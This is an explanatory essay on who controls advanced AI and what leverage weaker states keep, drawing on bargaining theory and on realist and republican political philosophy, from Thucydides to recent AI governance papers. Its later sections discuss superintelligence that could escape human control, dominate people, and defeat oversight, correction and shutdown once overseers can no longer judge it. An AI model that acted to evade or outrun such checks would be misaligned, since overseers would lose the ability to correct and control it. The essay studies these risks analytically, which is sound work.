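# Control of advanced AI and the leverage of weaker states and groups

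## What leverage is, and who controls advanced AI

Advanced AI means AI systems at least as capable as the best of late 2026, including possible systems that would outperform people at most intellectual work. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build such systems, and those two governments can decide by law who else may use them. Everyone else, from European and Indian ministries to the companies' own engineers, deals with these companies and governments as a customer, supplier, subject or rival.

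Some observers hold that the weak accept the terms that the strong set. Others expect a lead in AI to become lasting dominance, and still others expect rivals, suppliers and citizens to weaken any such dominance over time. Much of the dispute is about what the weaker parties can still offer, refuse or damage. This is a question about bargaining, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from economics and Cold War nuclear strategy.

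### Power, leverage and domination

An actor has power over others when it can bring about the outcomes it favours even if they resist. Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. It covers armies, monopolies and propaganda. Leverage is a narrower ability to change what another actor does by withholding something it wants or threatening harm it cannot easily avoid. A chipmaker that can stop deliveries has leverage over its customers, and a guerrilla movement has leverage over an occupier if it can make the occupation too painful to continue.

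A party's leverage in a negotiation depends on the other side's outside option, which is what the other side gets if they reach no agreement. For example, an American AI supplier has much less leverage when it threatens to walk away from a deal with a government if that government can use an open-weight model instead. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

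In republican political philosophy, domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. A country that runs its tax office on a foreign AI model is dominated in this sense if the supplier can switch the model off whenever it likes, even if the supplier has behaved scrupulously so far. A weak party can therefore benefit from a bargain and still be dominated.

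The most extreme lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Stead and Hobbs apply it to AI-enabled military and intelligence capabilities that could neutralise an adversary's deterrent and defences. As they use the term, a leader much richer than everyone else would not have a decisive strategic advantage if others could still do it serious harm.

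### Withholding and hurting

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. A state using brute force takes what it wants or keeps what it has, and only the enemy's strength matters. Force alone works only when the state doesn't need the enemy's cooperation. Coercion depends on what the enemy wants, because the enemy has to choose to comply. Schelling's example is a police officer's arm-hold. A blow can disable a man, but the officer needs him to walk to jail, and the hold gives him a reason to do so.

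Weaker groups have leverage when stronger ones need their cooperation, because they can withhold it. Workers can strike, soldiers can disobey, and a country can close its market or stop exporting a mineral. This leverage depends on how much the other side would lose without that cooperation, so it disappears if the other side has a good substitute.

The power to hurt does not depend on being useful. Schelling described the Algerian war as less a test of military strength than of which side would first find the pain unendurable. He observed that opposing strengths can cancel each other, but one side's pain does not reduce the other's, so a party far too weak to win may still get the stronger side to listen. But the threat works only if the victim knows what the other side demands and considers compliance less bad than the harm. The victim must also expect to be harmed if it refuses and spared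 if it complies, because a government that expects destruction whatever it does has no reason to give way.

Dependence makes it harder to distinguish the power to withhold a benefit from the power to harm. A firm that declines to sell a model to a hospital withholds a benefit, but if it cuts the hospital off after years of reliance, patients may suffer directly.

### A bargaining rule

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) asked how two parties who can gain by cooperating would divide the gain. He set conditions for a reasonable answer. The parties should not settle for a deal if another would suit both of them better. If their positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the outcome. Nash proved that the only division that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains,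 each measured against what that party would have without cooperation.

If the gain is something like money, which the parties can transfer and value in the same way, the rule gives each side its outside option plus half of what remains. With a joint gain of 100 and outside options of *s* for the strong side and *w* for the weak side, the strong side gets *s* + (100 − *s* − *w*)/2, or 50 + (*s* − *w*)/2.

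Suppose the strong side has an outside option of 20 and the weak side has one of 10. Together they can produce 100, which is 70 more than they could get separately. If they share that gain equally, the strong side gets 55 and the weak side gets 45. Now suppose AI replaces most of what the strong side used to buy from the weak side, raising the strong side's outside option to 80. Cooperation then adds only 10, and the split becomes 85 to 15. The weak side can still earn 10 alone, but its income from the deal has fallen by two thirds.

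Suppose next that the weak side can credibly threaten an action that would make the strong side lose 30 and the weak side lose 5. If talks broke down, the strong side would then have 50 and the weak side 5. That leaves 45 to divide, and the split moves back to 72.5 for the strong side and 27.5 for the weak side, even though nobody has carried out a threat. The weak side gains 12.5, half the difference between the two losses. It would gain nothing from a threat that hurt both sides equally.

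| Situation | Strong side if talks fail | Weak side if talks fail | Left to divide | Split (strong : weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 : 45 |
| AI raises the strong side's outside option | 80 | 10 | 10 | 85 : 15 |
| The weak side can also do credible harm | 50 | 5 | 45 | 72.5 : 27.5 |

The last row goes beyond Nash's first paper, which covers only cases where neither party can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations with threats.

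If AI raises the strong side's outside option in the example to 90, nothing remains to divide. The strong side loses nothing if the weak side refuses, and the weak side is left with its own 10. The weak side's threat is still worth 12.5, so automation can remove its power to withhold without reducing its power to hurt. Strong parties can threaten too. If the strong side in the table's last row could inflict a loss of 40 while losing 5 itself, the split would move to 90 for the strong side and 10 for the weak side.

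The model's most important omission is whether anyone believes the threat. Once talks have failed, striking leaves the weak side with 5, while holding back would leave it with 10, and the strong side can work this out too. The threat therefore needs another source of credibility: a reputation for retaliating, a response that leaders cannot call off, or a regime that would fall anyway if it gave in. If both sides put the chance that the weak side would follow through at one in five, its gain from the threat falls from 12.5 to 2.5.

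Nash also assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Governments don't have full information when they must guess what a rival's unreleased models can do and how much the rival fears. The rule covers only two parties, so it doesn't account for alliances among the weak, and it assumes that both will keep the deal. It also assumes that the strong side will bargain, but as Schelling noted, a country with enough force may take what it wants. The numbers in the example are invented, and only the direction of their change applies to real cases.

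### The companies at the front

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building and running one takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which the research organisation Epoch AI counts in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Five American developers had the most computing power available to them in 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so widely that their order is uncertain.

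The estimates do not yet cover Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. The ranking also does not measure model quality, since a developer with fewer chips may have the better model.

The companies that use chips also don't always own them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and its competitor Google. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Musk's company built for its own models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The same article tentatively estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, to open-weight models and to the recommendation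 systems behind advertising and social media feeds.

Several parties share control of a frontier model. The developer decides what the model will do and who may use it, while the owner of the data centre supplies the machines and could withdraw them. Both answer to the state whose law they operate under.

### American and Chinese shares of computing power

Published figures for China differ by a factor of two or three, mostly because they measure different things. The newest, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), are based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. An older set counts chips by the company that owns them. An even older set, which many writers still quote, adds up the performance of known chip clusters.

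| What the figure measures | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country where AI computing power has ended up since 2022, Chinese-made chips included | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Ownership at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
| Performance of known clusters, by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |

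The five companies in the second row, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share rose from 63 per cent at the start of 2024 to 71 per cent in Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025.

Each of the Chinese figures needs correcting. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. The ownership figure omits smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. With roughly 20 million sold worldwide, the median would raise the Chinese share from 5 per cent to 8 or 9 per cent. Neither the ownership figure nor the smuggling estimate includes capacity that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice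 American export rules generally permit.

China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11 per cent when the same chips are counted by electric power. Chinese chips draw more electricity for the same work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about twice as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's fleet needs. The October 2026 estimate is the best single guide for comparing what the two countries can do with their chips, because it is the most recent and counts computing power by where the chips are.

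*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' combined share at about 90 per cent. The October figures add up to 82, but some of the remaining 18 per cent belongs to American companies, which often build data centres abroad. Either way, computing power is far more concentrated than wealth. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while, as Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output and no country earns more than a quarter.

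### States, companies and citizens

States divide into producers, which host developers of frontier models, and the rest. Woodward and Rogoyski call the rest "dependent states" and argue that their access is a privilege the producer can withdraw within days, as Washington's June 2026 order on foreign access to two Anthropic models showed. Dependent states differ considerably. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as powers that hope to secure an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy, data centres or talent. Middle powers like these, which have substantial economies or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer, have more to withhold than poor countries do.

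States and companies also hold power over each other. By Segal's figures, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. Segal adds that companies could cut off a weaker state's access to models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Their own government is harder to pressure. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran, so each side had leverage over the other. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China, though its interests and those of the firms sometimes differ.

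The remaining relation is between rulers or owners and citizens. Hadshar argues that governments have had selfish reasons to look after their people, because healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more taxes and rebel less. Large projects have also needed many willing workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems did the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, those reasons would weaken. In terms of the bargaining rule, the rulers' outside option would improve while the citizens' stayed the same. Hadshar does not treat this as settled, since commercial competition could keep giving ordinary people access to better models.

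A change in one of these relations can alter the others. If a government took full command of its developers, it could use their systems against foreign states and its own population. A developer that could refuse its government would be a check on both uses, but it would also hold power of its own that no electorate had given it.

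## The realist view that justice binds only rough equals

Realists in international politics hold that states act for their own security and gain, and that justice has little force between them because no higher authority enforces it. Some realists make the narrower claim that justice applies only among rough equals, meaning parties that can each seriously hurt or help the others, so that none can safely ignore the rest. On this view, a party far stronger than the rest has no reason to deal justly with them. If advanced AI made a few states or companies that much stronger, everyone else would lose both the standing to object to their terms and the means to improve them.

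The view that justice binds only rough equals can be a prediction about how the strong behave or a judgement about what they owe. Cases of restraint by strong powers would be evidence against the prediction, but the judgement would not follow from any number of conquests. The tradition's main texts often move from one to the other without marking the change.

### The Melian dialogue

The best-known of these texts is in Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*, his history of the conflict between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens and its allies sent 38 ships and about 3,000 heavy infantry against the small island of Melos. The Melians were Spartan colonists who had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys, and the Melian magistrates met them without the public present. Thucydides cannot have had a transcript of the meeting. He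 explained elsewhere that he had speakers say what he thought the occasion required, while keeping to the general sense of what they had said.

The Athenians begin by ruling out appeals to justice. They will not claim to deserve their empire for having beaten Persia, and they ask the Melians not to plead that they have done Athens no wrong. They say both sides know that right is in question only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". In another translation of the *Melian Dialogue*, the standard of justice depends on "the equality of power to compel". The Melians protest that Athens has come as judge in its own cause, and that they can expect only war if they win the argument or slavery if they give way. But they accept the rule, so in nearly everything they say afterwards they are looking for leverage.

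The Melians first argue that Athens shares their interest in preserving appeals to fairness. Anyone in danger may one day need to make one, and if Athens falls, its enemies will make an example of it. This leverage depends on what others might do later, and the Athenians give it little weight. They reply that a rival empire like Sparta is less terrible to the defeated than subjects who rise up and overpower their rulers, and that they will take the risk.

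The Melians then ask how slavery could be as good for them as ruling would be for Athens. The envoys answer that the Melians would escape the worst and Athens would gain by not destroying them. In saying so, the envoys admit that Melos has something to bargain with, since a surviving city pays tribute and a siege takes men and money. This is enough to secure an offer that the Melians can keep their land if they become tributary allies, but not to secure their independence.

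The Melians propose to stay neutral, as friends of Athens and allies of neither side. The Athenians think this worse than open hostility, because their subjects would take it as a sign that Athens was afraid. They want to make Melos an example to other islanders, and the Melians can't prevent this, because defeating them would set the example just as well as their surrender would.

The Melians next warn that every neutral state will now expect an attack and join Athens's enemies. The Athenians reply that neutrals on the mainland worry them little, because their freedom makes them slow to take precautions. They see the danger in resentful subjects and independent islanders, such as the Melians, and consider this a reason to take Melos.

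In their remaining appeals, the Melians defend resistance. They say that a free people would be cowardly not to try everything, and that the fortunes of war are sometimes more even than the difference in numbers would lead one to expect. The Athenians answer that honour is at stake only in an equal contest, and that hope is for people with reserves, who can survive being wrong. The Melians also trust the gods to help them because they are in the right and Athens is in the wrong. The Athenians reply that gods and men alike rule wherever they can. They add that Athens did not make this law, and that the Melians would follow it too if they had the power.

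Spartan help is the only one of the Melians' appeals backed by an army, and the two sides argue about it longest. The Melians first say that kinship and shame will make Sparta come to their aid. When the Athenian envoys respond that the Spartans are notorious for treating what suits them as honourable, the Melians turn to Spartan self-interest, arguing that Sparta would lose its friends' confidence if it abandoned a colony. The Athenians answer that an ally looks for superior strength in those who ask for help, and that the cautious Spartans will not cross a sea that Athens controls. The Melians reply that ships can slip across a wide sea, and that Sparta could invade Athenian territory instead. The envoys answer that Athens has never abandoned a siege out of fear of anyone.

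The Melians repeated their offer of neutrality, and the Athenians walled in the city. Sparta never sent help. That winter its army marched against Argos but turned back at the frontier because the sacrifices were unfavourable. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines, and after the second attack Athens sent reinforcements. Then someone inside betrayed the city, and it surrendered without terms. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists on the island. The Melians made the conquest harder, but not hard enough to change Athenian policy.

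### Hobbes: the weakest can kill the strongest

Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides into English, built a political theory on the premise that people are roughly equal. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, because prudence is only experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time.

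Equality first produces conflict. If two people want the same thing and each has some hope of getting it, they become enemies. Each fears attack, so striking first is the safest policy for both. Without a common power to restrain them there is no law, and without law nothing is unjust. Fear of death gives them a reason to leave this condition. Each gives up the right to do anything he likes if the others do the same, because a person who did so alone would be open to attack. The argument works only if nobody, however strong or clever, is safe without an agreement.

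In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of the same book, Hobbes removed that condition. He asked what gives God the right to afflict people who have done nothing wrong, as in the story of Job, and answered that it comes from God's irresistible power. In his account, people set up rulers by consent only because no one could master all the rest by force. If one man had had irresistible power, he would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion.

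Hobbes allowed the weak to resist. By a right he meant a liberty, and he held that nobody can give up the liberty to resist a violent attack, so the conquered do no wrong by fighting back. He also thought that rulers with merely human power could not do as they pleased. He listed the violence of enemies as the natural punishment for injustice, and rebellion as the natural punishment for negligent government.

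Hobbes's equality premise is much weaker between states than between persons. A weak person can kill a strong one in his sleep, but a small island cannot destroy a powerful city that way. The island could seek allies, but in chapter 17 Hobbes warned that joining a few others gives no security if the enemy still has enough of an advantage to decide a war. His claim that people have roughly equal minds would also fail to extend to AI systems if they could run as thousands of copies and gather more experience in a day than a person gains in a lifetime. Enhanced humans would weaken the claim in a similar way.

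### Hume: creatures too weak to resent

David Hume argued in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that justice exists only because it is useful. He supported this by imagining changes to the ordinary conditions of life. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property, just as nobody now owns the air. If people cared for others as much as for themselves, they would not need promises. The rules also lapse in extreme want, and nobody blames shipwrecked sailors for seizing whatever will keep them afloat. Later philosophers call the conditions between these extremes, which include moderate scarcity and limited generosity, the circumstances of justice.

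Hume then imagined rational creatures living among us, so inferior in body and mind that they could never resist or make us feel their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not bind us, and they could have no rights or property against us. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote. These creatures may be very useful, since they obey every order, but their usefulness gives them no leverage because they cannot refuse.

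Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He also considered Native Americans and women. The superiority of Europeans over Native Americans, he wrote, "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", and Europeans abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. His wording suggests that the Europeans were mistaken, although he shared enough of their outlook to call Native Americans barbarous. He argued that men acting together are strong enough to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women can commonly break up the men's alliance and gain a share of the rights. He attributed this to women's charm, and he overstated how much they had won, since an English wife of his day had little property of her own. His point about alliances is sounder, because a ruling group that depends on acting together is vulnerable to any members who don't want to.

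### Gauthier: morality as a bargain

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave the idea its modern form. In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979), he took up John Rawls's remark that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. Economists define rationality as the pursuit of one's own interest, so any restraint on that pursuit looks irrational. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), which sets out his full theory, Gauthier replies that in many situations everybody does worse if each pursues their own interest directly.

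Suppose two countries fish the same sea. Each gains by catching more, whatever the other does, but the fish stock will collapse unless both limit their catch. A country that keeps to the limits when others do, and that others can recognise as reliable, will receive offers that nobody makes to a known cheat. On this account, morality is the set of restraints that such parties would agree on, so it can bind people who care nothing for one another.

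Gauthier did not let the parties bargain with threats. A party's starting position may not include anything it gained by making others worse off than they would have been without any contact. In the previous section's numerical example, this rule would cancel the 12.5 that the weak side gained by threatening harm, along with anything the strong side gained by threats. The rule protects a weak party that has something to offer, but the strong side accepts it only for the sake of the cooperation that follows. When the strong side's outside option rose to 90, nothing remained to divide, so it had no reason to seek an agreement or give up coercion. Gauthier accepted that, under his theory, a party that would do best by coercing a much weaker one has no reason to refrain.

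Great inequality could also undermine the theory's assumption that people can tell, at least roughly, who will keep an agreement. A party that could read everyone else's intentions and hide its own might benefit from their trust while cheating.

### The shared inference

Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier all argue that a party has reason to accept the restraints of justice only if it does better with them than without them, and that it does better with them only if others can hurt it when it wrongs them or can withhold something it wants. They conclude that a party has no reason to be just if others can do neither. The Athenian envoys treat this conclusion as common knowledge. The three philosophers and the envoys disagree about how weak a party must be before it loses its claim to justice, and about what protection it then keeps.

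| Text | What the weaker party must be able to do | What it keeps if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Athenians in Thucydides | Compel the other side on equal terms | Whatever terms suit the stronger side |
| Hobbes | Kill the stronger party, alone or with allies | The liberty to resist |
| Hume | Resist, or make its resentment felt | Gentle treatment, but no rights |
| Gauthier | Make cooperation worth more than coercion | Nothing that reason requires |

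Melos was far too weak to meet the Athenian test, but it would have met Hume's, since its people broke through the siege lines and forced Athens to send more troops. Almost every state and population today is similarly weaker than the United States or China but able to do damage if sufficiently provoked. On Hume's account, justice would still cover them, and only a power close to a decisive strategic advantage could put them outside it. A government that cites the realist tradition to justify ignoring a neighbour that is weaker but still able to resist is relying on the Athenian envoys, who were backed by an army and gave no argument for their standard.

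### Athens after Melos

The year after taking Melos, Athens sent a great fleet against Sicily and lost it. In 404 BC it surrendered to Sparta. *Thucydides's Melian Dialogue* (Maden, 2025), a short introduction to the text, quotes the scholar W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz, who takes these defeats as proof that the Athenians' self-interested logic was shortsighted. He writes that they ignored the argument that justice is useful to everyone in the long run and overestimated their strength.

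Several of the Melians' warnings came true. Thucydides later writes that after the disaster in Sicily, neutral Greeks wanted to join the war uninvited because they reckoned that a victorious Athens would have attacked them next. The historian Xenophon continued the story in his *Hellenica*. He writes that nobody in Athens slept on the night in 405 BC when the city learned it had lost its last fleet, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Help from Sparta came eleven years late, when the Spartan commander Lysander gave Melos back to its surviving people.

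None of this shows that the massacre caused the defeat. The Sicilian expedition would have been reckless even if Athens had never attacked Melos, and Persian money later paid for the fleet that defeated Athens. The neutrals acted only once Athens was already weakened, which fits the envoys' view of them quite well. The envoys were also right that Sparta would be a milder conqueror than Athens's other enemies. According to Xenophon, Corinth and Thebes wanted Athens destroyed, but the Spartans refused to enslave a city that had served Greece so well against Persia. They made the Athenians pull down their long walls and hand over nearly all their ships, then backed an oligarchy to rule them.

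The realist claim therefore holds as a prediction only in a weaker form. Sparta did rule where it could, but it let the Athenians live when it had them at its mercy, so no law of nature forced the Athenians to kill the Melians. One surrender is too little evidence to settle whether self-interest reliably restrains a dominant power.

### What the strong owe

The claim about obligation needs a different kind of test, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum supplied the most influential one in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that if justice is a bargain for mutual advantage among rough equals, it leaves out people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and animals, or considers them only after the main terms are set. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot threaten anyone, and their care may cost more than they will ever produce. On Gauthier's theory, a society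 that abandoned them would violate no rational restraint, and on Hume's it would be inhumane but not unjust.

Nussbaum argued that the mistake came from confusing who designs the principles of justice with whom the principles are for. Even if only people who can bargain are able to draw up an agreement, it need not protect only them. She started instead from what any person needs for a life with dignity, and held that everyone is entitled to a decent minimum, whatever they can offer in return.

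Gauthier's defenders can reply that Nussbaum changes the subject, because he set out to give reasons to people who care only about themselves and she offers such people none. The reply is fair, but it gives up the stronger half of the realist claim, that the powerful owe the weak nothing. If a selfish power would gain nothing by being just, it has no motive to be just, but it lacks an obligation only if obligations can come from advantage alone. Neither the fall of Melos nor anything else about how states behave supports that premise, and most people reject it in the case of infants, to whom they think we have obligations whether or not we benefit.

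### The kind master

Republican philosophers accept much of what realists say about power but draw the opposite conclusion. Philip Pettit, the best-known of them, holds that a power to interfere amounts to domination only if it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces its holder to take account of the weaker party's interests as the weaker party sees them. Hume's creatures are subject to this kind of power, however gently their masters treat them. Republicans think that being at another's mercy is itself a wrong done to them, whereas Hume thought their weakness meant that nobody owed them justice.

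Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the argument to a future AI far more intelligent than people. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Researchers who worry about such systems mostly ask how to make them care about human welfare. Sparrow answers that even a kind owner's pets are still pets, because their freedom lasts only as long as the owner's goodwill.

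He considers the objection that a friendly AI would interfere only in our interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. He replies that people ruled by a benevolent dictator are still unfree, because they could not resist if the dictator changed his mind. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. He would not be satisfied even by an AI that was certain never to turn against us, if it was still able to. It would have to be unable to act against our interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent. He concludes that a real risk of superintelligence is a strong reason to stop the research that might produce it.

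Sparrow has a good answer to anyone who offers kindness as a substitute for leverage, but his test is less helpful for comparing powerful actors. If the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, every large state already dominates its small neighbours, and the test barely distinguishes Athens before the siege from a scrupulous power that would never have landed troops. Pettit's definition does include the *extent* of domination, which allows for degrees. A country that can switch to another AI supplier, or appeal against a cut-off to an independent court, is less dominated than one that can only hope its access continues.

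### When separate checks fail together

Hume's creatures were inferior in mind as well as body. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks how inferiority of mind alone would affect political institutions. He considers an AI that governs people, rather than a state that uses AI against other states. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind. Citizens can follow the reasons officials give and can tell when an official has gone too far.

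He draws up six tests for any authority:

- Legitimacy: can it justify its decisions in terms that citizens can assess?
- Accountability: does it disclose what it does, answer for it and face penalties?
- Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down?
- Non-domination: can people effectively contest its decisions?
- Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels of government cannot?
- Resilience: can the wider system survive its failure?

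Rost first applies the tests to existing institutions, where experts know more than their overseers but not incomparably more. An independent central bank publishes its minutes, its governor testifies before the legislature, and politicians choose the next governor. These controls work separately, so if the minutes are obscure, legislators can still question the governor or appoint a new one.

He then imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with a limited constitutional mandate, a legal procedure for overriding it and regular votes on whether to renew it. He also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. It still fails four of the tests, for reasons that would apply to any version of the arrangement. Better design might help with two of the failures, since independent review could enforce the AI's mandate and several AI systems checking one another could make the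 arrangement more resilient. Fixing the failures of legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory, because existing theory does not explain what it means to contest a decision that nobody can understand. Fixing accountability and corrigibility depends on technical progress.

The paper's most original claim is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI independently. Overseers must understand its reasons, evaluate its results and recognise decisions they should contest. Once they lose that ability, the three checks no longer make up for one another's weaknesses, and a constitution's committees, hearings and votes could all continue without being useful.

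One objection to Rost is that he rigged the result by taking his tests from democratic theory. He replies that the tests produce mixed results for existing institutions, whereas rigged tests would fail everything. That shows only that the tests can distinguish between human institutions. A more serious problem is that he defines radical asymmetry as the point at which overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the checks to work, so the checks fail beyond that point by definition. His substantive claim is that the checks all depend on one thing, and he argues for it by analysing concepts, without data on how oversight breaks down in practice.

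The claim applies least well to penalties. An overseer can cut off an AI's electricity without understanding the AI's reasoning, provided that the AI cannot prevent it, just as a weaker state can stop shipments of a mineral without understanding a rival's models. But the overseer or the state may lose the ability to tell when to act. If it cannot distinguish a harmful decision from a harmless one, it will either use its power at the wrong moments or never use it.

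## The view that a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

On Hume's account, only a power close to a decisive strategic advantage could put other states outside justice. Some AI researchers and executives think that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, will have such an advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine. They illustrate it with quotations from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The argument has five steps:

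1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. A lead of a few months becomes a large lead in capability.
3. The leader converts better AI into military, economic and political superiority.
4. It uses that superiority before anyone else catches up.
5. It makes the result permanent by stopping every rival AI programme.

Lasting dominance also depends on the leader keeping control of its own AI throughout. Amadori and colleagues treat this assumption as the difference between those who expect such dominance and those who expect superintelligence to escape human control.

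As of late 2026, there is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research and that, in tests, it can break into well-secured computer networks. The other steps in the argument for lasting dominance rest on extrapolation and historical analogy.

### How a small lead could grow

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI effort by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability fell to about a tenth each year, while the computing power for running models grew about 2.5 times. These trends would let developers run 25 times as many AI researchers each year. If AI effort equalled human effort, the combined total would grow about 13-fold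 within a year. They conclude that the world would probably see a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect faster gains in mathematics and software than in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

Faster progress makes a given lead more valuable. If everyone moves ten times as fast, a country six months behind lacks five years' worth of advances at the old rate, rather than half a year's worth. People who expect lasting dominance also expect the lag itself to grow, because the leader's better AI does better research. Segal accepts that if AI could rapidly improve itself, middle powers would never catch up.

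The delay will lengthen only if followers cannot copy or steal what the leader discovers. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that American companies' security was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even the trained models.

### Evidence from inside one company

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. On the scale it used, an AI leads a task when it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.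 None of the work was fully autonomous. The figure may be too high because Anthropic used its own product as the judge, and it does not measure how much each task contributes to progress.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided a more independent estimate in November 2026 after 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI. Researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

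The improvement may be smaller than it looks. METR cautioned that the index could exaggerate real gains because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

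Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain had not yet shown up in the pace of progress, which had only doubled. The study is good evidence that AI accelerates AI research, but it doesn't show whether a lead grows, because it covers only one company and rivals may have sped up just as much.

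### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) uses the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, to show how much a technological lead matters in war. He wrote that Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and that the coalition at best barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers to dislodge an entrenched force, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours.

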